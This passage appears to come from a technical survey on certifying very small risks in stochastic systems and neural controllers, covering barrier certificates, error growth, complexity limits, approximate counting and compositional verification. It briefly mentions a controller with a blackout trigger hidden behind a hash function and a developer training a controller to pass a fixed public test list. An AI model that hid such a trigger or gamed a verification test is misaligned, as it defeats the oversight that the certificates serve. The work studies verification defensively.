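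This example assumes that the verifier has the probability of each state at each step. If it can establish only that the variable is still inside the safe region, it must use the worst position, just short of the boundary, where the chance of crossing at the next step is 2.3%. Adding that chance over 1,000 steps gives a bound above 1.

Certificates that may rise a little at each step, described earlier, lie between these extremes. Control theorists call them *c-martingales*, where c is the permitted rise, and *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) proves the bound V(start) + cT for T steps. To keep this bound below one in a million over 1,000 steps, c must be below 10⁻⁹, and lower still if V(start) uses up part of the limit. In the example, the best certificate of the form e^(θ(x² − 4)) needs a c of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁸. The bound is then 6.5 × 10⁻⁵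 for 1,000 steps and about 50% for 8 million steps, both more than 30 times the true risk. The longer horizon raises the bound and the true risk by about the same factor, so the bound is no looser.

*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) lets the permitted rise depend on the state. The resulting bounds are never worse than those from a c-martingale and are often better, especially when there is a lot of noise.

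A longer horizon does make a bound looser when the system eventually becomes safe. The earlier random walk stops for good at −50, usually within a few hundred steps. Its total risk over any longer horizon is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. A certificate with the same starting value and a c of 10⁻⁹ gives a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 steps and 0.8% for 8 million steps. The true supermartingale for this walk has a c of zero, so its bound is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ for any horizon.

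*Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that a true supermartingale requires a form of stability and may not exist. A supermartingale would be useless for the noisy variable above, which is certain to reach harm eventually.

Small errors in a grid model can have the same effect. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) shows this by taking a system that stays safe forever and adding a tiny chance of jumping into danger at each step. The two systems are almost identical over one step, but the altered one is certain to fail eventually. So a grid model's one-step accuracy, however high, can't by itself give a useful bound for an unlimited horizon.

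If the danger fades over time, the verifier can split the problem at a time T. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) uses an exponential certificate to show that the risk remaining after T shrinks exponentially with T. The verifier then analyses the period up to T in detail and adds the small bound on the risk after T. If the remaining risk starts at no more than 1 and falls by 1% per step, it is below 10⁻⁷ after about 1,600 steps.

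### When errors multiply

Errors in probabilities only add up from step to step, because averaging can't enlarge them, but errors in positions can multiply. Many verifiers for neural controllers calculate a box that contains every state the system could have reached, then start the next step from that box. If the system pushes neighbouring states apart, the box grows even when each calculation is nearly exact.

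*SJEPA* (2026) gives the standard formula in a study of learned models. If each step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies existing errors by at most a factor A, and the starting point is exact, the error after T steps is at most δ(A^T − 1)/(A − 1), or δT if A is 1. With an error of 10⁻⁹ per step, the limits are:

| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
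| 0.9 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10³³ |

If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9, the total error soon stops growing. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, the bound becomes useless long before 1,000 steps, and making the calculation a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only about 70 steps.

This growth doesn't always make the *probability* of harm hard to bound. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer use the example of a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the fractional part. If an engineer knows the starting number to within a billionth, after 30 steps it could be anywhere between 0 and 1. But if the starting number is uniformly random, it stays uniformly random at every step, so at step 30 it has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of being in the top millionth of the range.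 *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) even found a smaller error bound for a system that multiplies its state by 1.2 at each step than for one that multiplies it by 0.8. Stretching spreads the probability more thinly, which makes errors in the density smaller.

Boxes can also grow when the real set of states doesn't. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. If the set starts as an upright square, the smallest upright square that contains it after one step has sides 1.41 times as long. The verifier then rotates this larger square and encloses it in another, which is wider by the same factor. After 20 steps its box is 1,024 times as wide as the original, although the real set has only turned. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*.

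Calculating two steps at once would avoid the growth in this example, because a square turned by 90 degrees fits exactly into its old outline. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) suggests calculating many steps at once for neural controllers, though the formula is much more complicated when each step passes through a neural network. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits the starting box into smaller boxes and follows each one separately. This can make the result much tighter, but halving the box along every variable produces 1,024 boxes in ten dimensions and about a million in twenty.

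## Is it computationally hard to bound a small probability closely?

Grids, certificates and boxes all need exponentially more computation as a model gains variables, but a better method may exist. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs whatever the method. Getting within a constant factor of every probability, however tiny, is almost certainly infeasible for general models, but checking a risk against a fixed limit is much easier.

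Complexity theory sorts problems into classes. *P* contains the problems a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *#P* contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many such proofs there are. *BPP* contains the yes-or-no problems a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

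The best-known NP problem is *satisfiability*, which is to decide whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A setting that works is a short proof that the answer is yes. Finding one can be much harder than checking it, and a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Lance Fortnow listed P ≠ NP as still unproved, and didn't expect AI to settle it soon, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the blog Computational Complexity. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%.

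### Zero or not zero

A Boolean circuit is a program without loops, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. An engineer can turn a controller and its world model into such a circuit for any fixed time horizon. The inputs are the random bits that determine the weather and the breakdowns, and the output is 1 if harm occurs. With n fair random bits, the probability of harm p is the number of combinations of input bits that give 1, divided by 2ⁿ.

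Suppose somebody had a fast verifier that worked on every circuit and whose bounds were never more than c times too high:

p ≤ U ≤ c × p

Someone could then use the verifier to solve satisfiability by treating the formula as a circuit. If no setting makes the formula true, p is 0, so U, which is at most c × p, is also 0. If at least one setting does, p is at least 1/2ⁿ, so U is above 0. Checking whether U is zero therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. This works for any c, so the problem is just as hard for a verifier whose bound may be a trillion times too high. Such a verifier can exist only if P = NP. A randomised one would put all of NP inside BPP, which hardly any researcher expects either.

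Dalrymple wanted powerful AI systems to search for the certificates, but short certificates may not always exist. If every circuit had a short, easily checked certificate for a bound within a factor of c, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no such proof, a conjecture known as NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, some perfectly safe systems have no short certificate for a bound this tight, so even a powerful AI could not find one.

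For example, suppose a controller blacks out the grid only if the cryptographic hash of a 256-bit sensor reading equals one particular value. Hash functions scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody should be able to work backwards from the value to the reading. To certify that the risk is exactly zero, a verifier would have to show that no reading gives that value.

### A fixed limit

The operator of this grid hardly needs to know whether p is exactly zero. If the readings are random and only one of them causes a blackout, p is about 10⁻⁷⁷, and a regulator with a limit of one in a million would accept that as readily as zero.

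A more useful verifier distinguishes a risk of at most one in a million from a risk of at least two in a million. Sampling can do this for any circuit. In 100 million simulated runs, the first risk produces at most 100 harmful runs on average and the second at least 200. With a cut-off of 150, the chance of confusing them is below one in a thousand, and more runs can make it arbitrarily small. The satisfiability argument doesn't apply here, because a formula with one solution among 2¹⁰⁰ settings has a p far below both thresholds.

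One in a million is about 2⁻²⁰, so looking for a risk of that size by sampling is roughly like solving satisfiability with 20 variables, where a computer can try all million settings. Russell's limit was 10⁻¹⁷ per action, or about 2⁻⁵⁶, and a search of that size is at the edge of what anyone could do. Sampling becomes infeasible when the limit keeps shrinking as the model grows. The problem also becomes as hard as exact counting if the verifier has to decide whether p is above or below the limit, however close p is to it.

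Nondeterminism makes the problem as hard as before, even when the verifier only has to distinguish widely separated probabilities. When a saboteur chooses the sensor reading, for example, the worst-case probability of a blackout is 1 if some reading causes a blackout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that could tell these two cases apart could solve satisfiability.

### Proofs without a confidence parameter

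To get a bound without a δ for a general circuit, the verifier needs either a deterministic algorithm or a certificate.

*Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (2016) describes the *circuit acceptance probability problem*, which is to estimate, within a small additive error, the fraction of inputs on which a given circuit outputs 1. *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism* (2021) defines the randomised version, where the estimate may be off by more than ε with probability at most δ. For a limit of one in a million, an ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ would be small enough. Sampling achieves this in polynomial time, but two inspectors who run the same test get slightly different estimates.

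*Derandomising* an algorithm means replacing its random choices with fixed ones. A deterministic polynomial-time method for the circuit problem would derandomise every algorithm in BPP and so prove that P = BPP, which most theorists expect to be true. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fully derandomised algorithms that use very little memory. Those algorithms correspond to models with few enough states to go through one by one, which verifiers could already solve exactly with linear equations. The result does not settle the problem for general circuits.

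A counting argument explains the optimism. There are about 2 to the power of 46 million circuits with a million gates. Suppose an engineer draws 10¹⁵ random inputs and keeps them as a fixed list. For any given circuit, the chance that testing it on the list fails to distinguish a probability of one in a million from two in a million is at most about e to the power of −68 million. The chance of such a failure for at least one of the circuits is at most about e to the power of −36 million. Almost every list of that length therefore works for every circuit of that size, but it is hard to prove that a particular list does.

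Such a list would work even if its contents were public. A developer couldn't cheat by training a controller to behave well on exactly those inputs, provided that the controller and world model together fit into a million gates. A test of 3 million runs lacks this protection, so it needs a beacon. But the list must grow at least in proportion to the size of the circuit, so the method is no use for very large AI models.

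Clemens Lautemann found a certificate without a δ in 1983. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives his formula, which works for the risk test as follows:

1. Combine many simulated runs into one long random string y, whose runs vote on whether the system is safe. With enough runs, the vote is almost never wrong.
2. As the certificate, supply a short list of strings z₁, z₂ and so on. Combining y with one of them flips the bits of y wherever that string has a 1.
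3. Check that for *every* y, at least one of these combinations votes "safe".

If the system is safe, nearly all strings give the answer "safe", and some short list covers every y. If it is dangerous, so few strings give that answer that no short list covers every y. The certificate is short and has no δ, but the third step applies to every possible y, and checking it is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution.

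Proving that every circuit has an easily checked certificate would be a breakthrough. *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016) explains that if certificates let a checker beat trying all 2ⁿ inputs by more than any polynomial factor, then certain problems have no small circuits. Theorists have found such statements very difficult to prove. So a general method for proving risk limits without a δ probably exists, but a proof of it is unlikely soon. Since making δ tiny takes little computation, the missing proof matters mainly to people who want a bound that doesn't depend on random numbers.

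### Counting exactly, and counting roughly

Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that when each link in a network fails at random, computing the probability that two points stay connected is as hard as any problem in #P. He proved the same of the *permanent*, a sum of products of a matrix's entries. When the entries are 0 and 1, the permanent counts the ways to pair up two groups, such as repair crews and jobs they can do. Finding one such pairing is easy, so counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is not.

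These results show that the problems are as hard as any in #P, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) confirms that nobody knows whether #P has polynomial-time algorithms. The post explains Anthropic's proof, from November 2026, that additions and multiplications alone can't compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. The proof doesn't assume P ≠ NP, but it leaves open the possibility of a fast algorithm that uses other operations, such as comparing numbers or inspecting their digits.

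In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a paper from OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had used to argue that particular problems need exponential time. The hypothesis held that satisfiability takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, even for formulas that are an AND of clauses with three variables each. Both papers' algorithms are deterministic and count the solutions as well as finding them, so they compute exact probabilities with no δ.

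OpenAI's algorithms don't help a verifier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the better of the two versions tries every setting of the variables if the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the method gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The argument about zero and non-zero probabilities still stands because it assumes only that P ≠ NP.

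In 1983, Larry Stockmeyer showed that approximate counting is much easier than exact counting. A randomised algorithm can estimate any count in #P to within a small relative error if it can call a subroutine that solves NP problems. No fast subroutine is known for all of NP, but satisfiability solvers handle many large formulas well, so the theorem became the basis for practical tools.

The tools rely on *hashing*, which here means using random rules to cut a large set into small ones. Suppose a grid model encodes its random events in 60 bits, and 2³⁰ of the 2⁶⁰ possible scenarios end in a blackout. The program picks some of the bits at random and keeps only the scenarios in which an even number of them are 1. Each such rule removes about half of the remaining blackout scenarios, so after 24 rules about 64 are left, give or take 8, and a solver can list them all. Multiplying 64 by 2²⁴ gives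 2³⁰, so the probability of a blackout is 2³⁰/2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion. Repeating the procedure with new rules and taking the median makes a badly wrong answer very unlikely.

Plain simulation would need billions of runs to produce a few of these blackouts. Hashing has the same relative error whether there are 2³⁰ blackout scenarios or 2¹⁰, and if there are none, the solver can prove that directly. The heavy computation shifts to the solver, which has to find the remaining scenarios and then prove that there are no others. That proof may take too long for a complicated controller.

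*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) addresses programming errors in ApproxMC, a hashing-based counter. It proves the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. A modified version of the counter produces a certificate that a verified checker can confirm. The certificate includes a proof that a small set contains no further solutions. The final theorem still allows a probability δ of error, because the random rules may happen to divide the solutions unevenly. A user who trusts the checker and the source of random numbers doesn't have to trust the counter.

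### Where even rough answers are hard

Bayesian networks are models in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating *conditional* probabilities in them is hard even to within an additive error just under one half. Observing something very rare can turn a tiny probability into a large one. Take a formula with n variables, set each at random, and toss a fair coin. An alarm sounds in two cases:

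- the coin shows heads and the formula is true
- the coin shows tails and every variable is false

If s settings make the formula true, the probability of heads given the alarm is s/(s + 1). This is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least one half otherwise, so even a crude estimate would solve satisfiability. A grid operator can run into this problem when estimating tonight's risk given very unusual sensor readings. If the readings are common, the operator can simulate many evenings and estimate the risk from those that match.

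In 1996, Dan Roth extended the hardness results to formulas that look easy. Suppose a blackout requires every backup line to be out, each line is out if either of two parts has failed, and some lines share parts. The probability of a blackout is clearly above zero, since all the parts might fail. Roth showed that approximating the probability in such systems is still NP-hard, even to within an enormous factor.

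The difficulty is finding the smallest set of failures that disables every backup, because sets of that size account for most of the risk when failures are rare. Suppose six parts are split into two groups of three, and each pair of parts within a group forms a backup that fails if either part fails. All the backups are out only if at least two parts fail in each group. If each part fails independently with probability 0.001, the risk is about 9 × 10⁻¹².

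A quick verifier might pick backups that share no parts, here one from each group, and multiply their chances of being out. This gives a sound bound of 0.002 × 0.002, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. The bound fails a one-in-a-million test and is over 400,000 times too high, because it in effect proves only that a blackout needs at least two failures, when it needs four.

This shortcut always establishes at least half the number of failures needed. A computer can easily do better for six parts by trying every combination, but doing much better may be impossible for thousands of parts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof, released by OpenAI in October 2026, that approximating the smallest such set to within any factor below two is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no fast verifier can guarantee much more than half the correct exponent for every model of this kind.

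Partial observation also makes the worst-case probability harder to compute. If a model has a list of states and one person who makes choices and sees everything, a verifier can compute that probability in time polynomial in the number of states. *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists a slightly slower method for games of chance between two opponents. But real people don't see everything. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that with partial observation, solving the problem for even a fixed number of steps is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, a class thought to be much larger than NP. Madani, Hanks and Condon later proved that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always tell a worst-case probability near 0 from one near 1, whether or not P = NP.

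A verifier can avoid the difficulty by assuming that the person sees everything. This keeps the bound sound but can make it useless. Suppose a saboteur has one attempt to guess a random six-digit code that shuts down the grid. The true worst-case probability of a shutdown is one in a million, but the verifier's bound is 1, because a saboteur who can see the code always succeeds.

### Randomness and volume

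Researchers have proved that randomness helps with one well-studied problem, which is finding the volume of a *convex* region (one without dents or holes) in n dimensions when you can only check whether a given point is inside it. A verifier would face this problem if the dangerous states formed such a region and it could only check one point at a time.

György Elekes proved in 1986 that no deterministic method can closely bound the volume of every convex region in polynomial time if it can only ask whether chosen points lie in the region. Suppose the region lies within an n-dimensional ball, and the verifier asks about N points in the ball and gets the answer "yes" each time. The region might be the whole ball, or only the smallest convex shape containing those points. Elekes showed that this shape fills at most N/2ⁿ of the ball. With 100 dimensions and a million questions, the two possible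 volumes differ by a factor of at least 10²⁴.

A few years later, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found a randomised method that gets within a small relative error in polynomial time. It uses a series of nested regions, each only somewhat smaller than the one before, and estimates the ratio of sizes between each consecutive pair by sampling, much as splitting does for rare events. *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (2020) cites a faster version by Lovász and Vempala.

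Elekes's proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only verifiers that treat the region as a black box. A verifier that can read the formula for the region may do better. For example, if the region is a rectangular box, the verifier can multiply the lengths of the sides to find its volume.

### A list of failure conditions

Approximating a small probability is much easier when harm means that *at least one* of a list of simple conditions holds. Engineers often describe failures this way, for example by listing the combinations of broken parts that would bring a system down. Logicians call a formula with this structure a DNF (disjunctive normal form).

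Adding up the probabilities of the conditions gives a sound upper bound without a δ. With m conditions, the sum is at most m times the true probability, because the true probability is at least that of the most likely condition. If the conditions rarely occur together, the sum is almost exact. The satisfiability argument doesn't apply here, because it is easy to check whether any of the listed conditions can occur.

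Overlaps can still make the bound far too high. Suppose a blackout happens if a main transformer fails and at least one of 1,000 old switches is stuck. The transformer fails with probability 10⁻⁷, and each switch is stuck half the time. For each switch, the probability that the transformer fails while that switch is stuck is 5 × 10⁻⁸. These 1,000 probabilities add up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, well above one in a million. But at least one switch is practically always stuck, so the true risk is 10⁻⁷, 500 times lower than the sum.

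Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way to correct for overlaps in 1983. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains the method, which for this grid has four steps:

1. Pick one of the conditions at random, with likelier conditions picked more often. Here all 1,000 are equally likely.
2. Draw a random scenario in which that condition holds. The program sets the transformer to failed and the chosen switch to stuck, then draws the other switches as usual.
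3. Count the scenario only if the chosen condition is the *first* on the list that holds in it.
4. Multiply the fraction of scenarios counted by the sum of the probabilities.

A scenario in which 500 switches are stuck can come up through 500 different conditions, but the third step counts it only for the first. Each blackout scenario therefore contributes its probability exactly once. In this example the program counts about 0.2% of the scenarios, and 0.002 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ gives the correct 10⁻⁷.

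Every scenario that the program draws is a blackout, so it spends no draws on uneventful evenings. The fraction it counts is at least 1/m, however rare blackouts are. The program needs at most 4m/ε² × ln(2/δ) draws to get within a relative error of ε. The next table compares this number with the draws that plain simulation needs for the same accuracy, using an ε of 10% and a δ of one in a million.

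| Chance that the transformer fails | True risk | Sum of the conditions | Karp–Luby draws | Plain simulation runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 million | 58 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.8 million | 58 trillion |
| 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.8 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ |

This is a form of importance sampling, but it can't miss an unforeseen kind of failure, because the list contains every failure in the model. But the result will be too low if an engineer compiled the list by hand and left out a condition.

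The method also works for other collections of sets, provided the program can compute the size of each set, draw a random member of it, and test whether a given scenario belongs to it (*Notes on Randomized Algorithms*). The sets can be convex regions of continuous quantities if the program uses the randomised volume methods. *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* (2023) uses a modified version to count the sequences of a given length that a simple pattern-matching machine accepts. An engineer could use this to estimate the risk of a dangerous sequence of events, such as a line failure followed within three steps by a demand spike.

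Removing δ is harder. *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm* (2012) gives a deterministic method for DNFs, but only with an additive error ε. One step drops conditions that need too many things to happen at once. With 1,000 conditions and an ε of 10⁻⁷, the method can drop any condition that requires more than about 33 fair coin tosses to land a certain way, because the probability that at least one such condition is met is below 10⁻⁷. A stricter limit on risk requires a smaller ε, so the method has to keep longer conditions and needs more computation.

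### Systems built for checking

The hardness results apply to verifiers that must work for *every* circuit or network of a given kind. An engineer who wants to certify one controller needs only a method that works for that controller, and can often design the controller to suit the method. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) makes a similar point about NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. Good tools now solve many practical instances, so proving a problem NP-complete is a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

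The examples above suggest that a designer can make a small probability easier to bound by keeping the list of states short, arranging for harm to follow only from a known list of simple conditions, or keeping parts separate so that few backups depend on the same one. An AI system that proposes a controller can build the certificate along with it, which is usually easier than finding one for someone else's finished program. A gatekeeper can then reject any system without a certificate, including a controller with a trigger hidden behind a hash function.

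Some safe systems would also fail this test. Complexity theory's theorems guarantee only that hard cases exist, so they don't show how much performance a designer has to give up to build a system that can be checked. They also don't show that ordinary systems are easy to verify. Training a controller purely for performance does nothing to make it easy to verify, even though nobody designed it to be hard.

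## Can a system be certified part by part without losing the small bound?

A designer who wants a system to be easy to check usually builds it from parts with few connections between them. Ten parts with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ states together, but a verifier that can examine the parts one at a time has only 10,000 states to check. However, the safety of one part usually depends on what the other parts do. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* handles this dependence by proving a property of each part under stated assumptions about the rest, then proving that the rest satisfies those assumptions.

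### A controller and a device

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, gave such a rule for systems that have both probabilities and choices without probabilities. It concerns two parts M₁ and M₂, an assumption A and a guarantee G:

1. Show that M₁ satisfies A with probability at least a, whatever the rest of the system does.
2. Show that in any surroundings where A holds with probability at least a, M₂ ensures that G holds with probability at least g.
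3. Conclude that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least g.

Both A and G must be properties whose violation a finite-state machine can detect after finitely many steps, such as "the device never fails".

In their example, M₁ is a controller that switches off a device M₂ when it detects a problem. The controller should send a warning before the shutdown signal, but it omits the warning with probability 0.2. M₂ always switches off correctly if it gets the warning, and fails with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. The whole system therefore fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

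To get this result part by part, the verifier uses the assumption that the warning comes before the shutdown. It checks the controller alone and confirms that this assumption holds with probability at least 0.8. It then checks the device alone, in the worst environment that still sends the warning at least 80% of the time. That environment omits the warning exactly 20% of the time, and the device fails in a tenth of those cases. This gives a bound of 0.02, so checking the parts separately has not loosened the bound.

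Finding the worst surroundings means solving a linear program, which takes time polynomial in the size of the device model combined with the machines for A and G. The number of states in the controller does not affect the difficulty of this step.

Sometimes each part can satisfy its assumption only with help from the other. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have another rule for this case. The verifier proves a simple property of M₂, uses it to prove a property of M₁, and uses that to prove the guarantee for M₂. The argument isn't circular because the first proof needs no assumptions.

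### What the case studies gained and lost

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on two protocols. In the consensus protocol, several computers must agree on a value, and an error means they haven't agreed by a certain round. In Zeroconf, a computer joining a network picks an address and sends probes to find out whether another machine already uses it. An error means taking an address that is in use or, in the version with a deadline, not being ready in time. The table compares checking the whole model with checking its parts.

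| Model | States in the whole | Time, whole | Risk, whole | Time, parts | Bound, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 2 computers, 5 rounds | 671,894 | 1,347 s | 0.000002 | 8.8 s | 0.000002 |
| Consensus, 3 computers, 3 rounds | 1.4 million | 18,971 s | 0.229 | 30 s | 0.229 |
| Consensus, 3 computers, 4 rounds | 150 million | 78,955 s | 0.052 | 376 s | 0.052 |
| The same, with a larger coin-tossing protocol | 2 billion | Out of memory | Unknown | 472 s | 0.0006 |
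| Zeroconf, 4 probes | 313,541 | 104 s | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 22 s | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 592 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 108 s | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf, 2 probes, with a deadline | 106,177 | 63 s | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 171 s | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

For consensus, the method was up to 640 times faster, and the bounds matched the exact answers wherever PRISM could compute them. For Zeroconf with eight probes and no deadline, the true risk is below one in a billion, but the certified bound is about 9,500 times higher and fails a one-in-a-million test. Checking the whole model took less than ten minutes and showed that the risk was well below one in a million. With a deadline, the bound is only four times the true value, but computing it took longer than checking the whole model.

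The two protocols differ in how their parts interact. The consensus protocol tosses a shared coin in each round, and tosses in different rounds are independent, so a separate rule lets the verifier multiply their probabilities. In Zeroconf, the new computer and the existing network exchange messages throughout.

### What an interface leaves out

A small change to the controller example shows how dividing a system into parts can loosen the bound so much. Suppose the controller omits the warning once in 1,000 shutdowns. The device has a hidden defect on one shutdown in 1,000, and the defect matters only if there was no warning. The controller can't detect the defect, so the risk per shutdown is one in a million.

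When the verifier examines the device alone, it must allow for any surroundings that send the warning at least 99.9% of the time. Some surroundings fail to send it exactly when the device has the defect, so the bound is one in 1,000, a thousand times too high. The bound is this loose because the assumption includes the probability of a missing warning but not the fact that missing warnings are unrelated to defects.

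In the original example this couldn't happen, because the device's random failure came after the warning, too late for the surroundings to react to it. An engineer could fix the altered model in the same way, but would first have to notice that the order matters. The fix is to have the model determine whether there is a defect only when the shutdown signal arrives, which leaves the overall risk the same and lowers the bound to one in a million.

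Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe a way to check how much looser the bound becomes when the system is certified in parts. The verifier takes the device behaviour that produced the worst case, holds it fixed, and combines it with the real controller. The risk of this combination is a lower limit on the worst-case risk of the whole system. If this lower limit is close to the certified bound, the bound is tight. The combined model is usually much smaller than the full one, so the calculation may be possible even when checking the full model isn't.

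Engineers originally had to write the assumptions by hand, and a poor choice could make the bound useless. In *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker used a learning algorithm to generate the assumptions.

### Sharing out one in a million

If harm can start in any of 1,000 parts, the simplest approach is to add up their risks. As with the yearly budget for actions, this is sound even if the failures aren't independent. To keep the sum below one in a million, the average risk per part must be below one in a billion.

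Certifying each part separately takes far more sampling than testing the whole system. Under the zero-failure rule, testing one part to one in a billion takes 3 billion clean runs, so 1,000 parts need 3 trillion, while testing the assembled system to one in a million takes 3 million. Runs of a single part are shorter, but not by the factor of a million needed to make up the difference. For grid methods with an additive error, the number of cells also grows by a factor of a thousand for each variable in the part.

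Exact methods work much better, since checking 1,000 parts with 1,000 states each means checking only a million states. If a proof shows that 990 of the parts can never cause harm in the model, the allowed risk of one in a million can be divided among the other ten, giving each a limit of one in ten million.

As with a list of failure conditions, overlaps make the sum too high, here by up to a thousand times. The bound can also loosen along a chain in which each part relies on a guarantee from the one before. If each interface in turn doubles the bound, it will be about a thousand times too high after ten interfaces and about a million times too high after twenty.

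### Newer ways of joining parts

The interfaces between parts are simpler when a system runs the parts one after another. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) represents a system as boxes joined by wires, where each box is a small model with choices and probabilities. A run enters a box at one point and leaves it at another. A storm response might have boxes for isolating the damage and restoring power, with exits for "stable", "weakened" and "blackout". What happens in later boxes depends on the earlier ones only through the exit the run took. The method computes the best expected reward for the whole diagram. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a chosen exit, the result is the highest probability of reaching that exit.

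Choices inside a box complicate this. An operator might reduce the chance of an immediate blackout by accepting a higher chance of a weakened grid, and whether that is wise depends on what comes next. In *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) therefore keep a curve of the best available trade-offs for each box. Storing the exact curve is often impractical, so they approximate it from both sides and get sound bounds on the probability of reaching an exit. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) later takes a similar approach to check whether something desirable keeps happening forever with probability 1. The yes-or-no answer gives no limit on the risk in any particular year.

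*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to neural controllers. An agent has to cross a floor of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbs its movement. A method that trained one network for the whole journey could not certify anything. Žikelić and colleagues split the journey into short trips, trained a network and a supermartingale certificate for each, and multiplied the certified probabilities of success. The bounds for individual trips ranged from 57.7% to 75.1%. The chosen route has three trips, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, so the bound for the whole journey is about 33%.

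Dividing the task into three trips made a guarantee possible, but the certified bound on the probability of failure is 67%. For an overall bound of one in a million, each trip would need a bound of about one in three million.

Žikelić and colleagues also proved a tighter formula for such certificates. If the score is at most 1 at the start and at least λ at a wall, the older formula bounds the probability of failure at 1/λ. The new one multiplies this by γ^N, where γ is the factor by which the score shrinks on average at each step and N is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could reach a wall. With γ at 0.99 and their other settings, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 lowers the bound from about 0.13% to about 2 × 10⁻¹². But these settings limit the slope of the score to 5 per unit of distance, and the floor is only 3 units wide, so the score can't rise by more than 30 between any two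 points on it. Even a λ of 100 would need a steeper certificate, which is harder to check.

Parts of a system may also need different kinds of model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework for such systems. The paper's example is a robotic arm that helps a person put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds. Another gives the probability that a camera system correctly judges whether the person is comfortable. ULTIMATE inserts these numbers into a model of the dressing and computes the probability that the dressing fails. It can also solve for the numbers together when models depend on each other.

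The probability that ULTIMATE outputs is a sound bound only if the inputs are sound, and ULTIMATE estimates some of them from data. A single error rate also doesn't show whether a second look at the same person would repeat a mistake. If the camera system misjudges one person in 1,000, a model that treats the two looks as independent would put the chance of two mistakes at one in a million, when it could be as high as one in 1,000.

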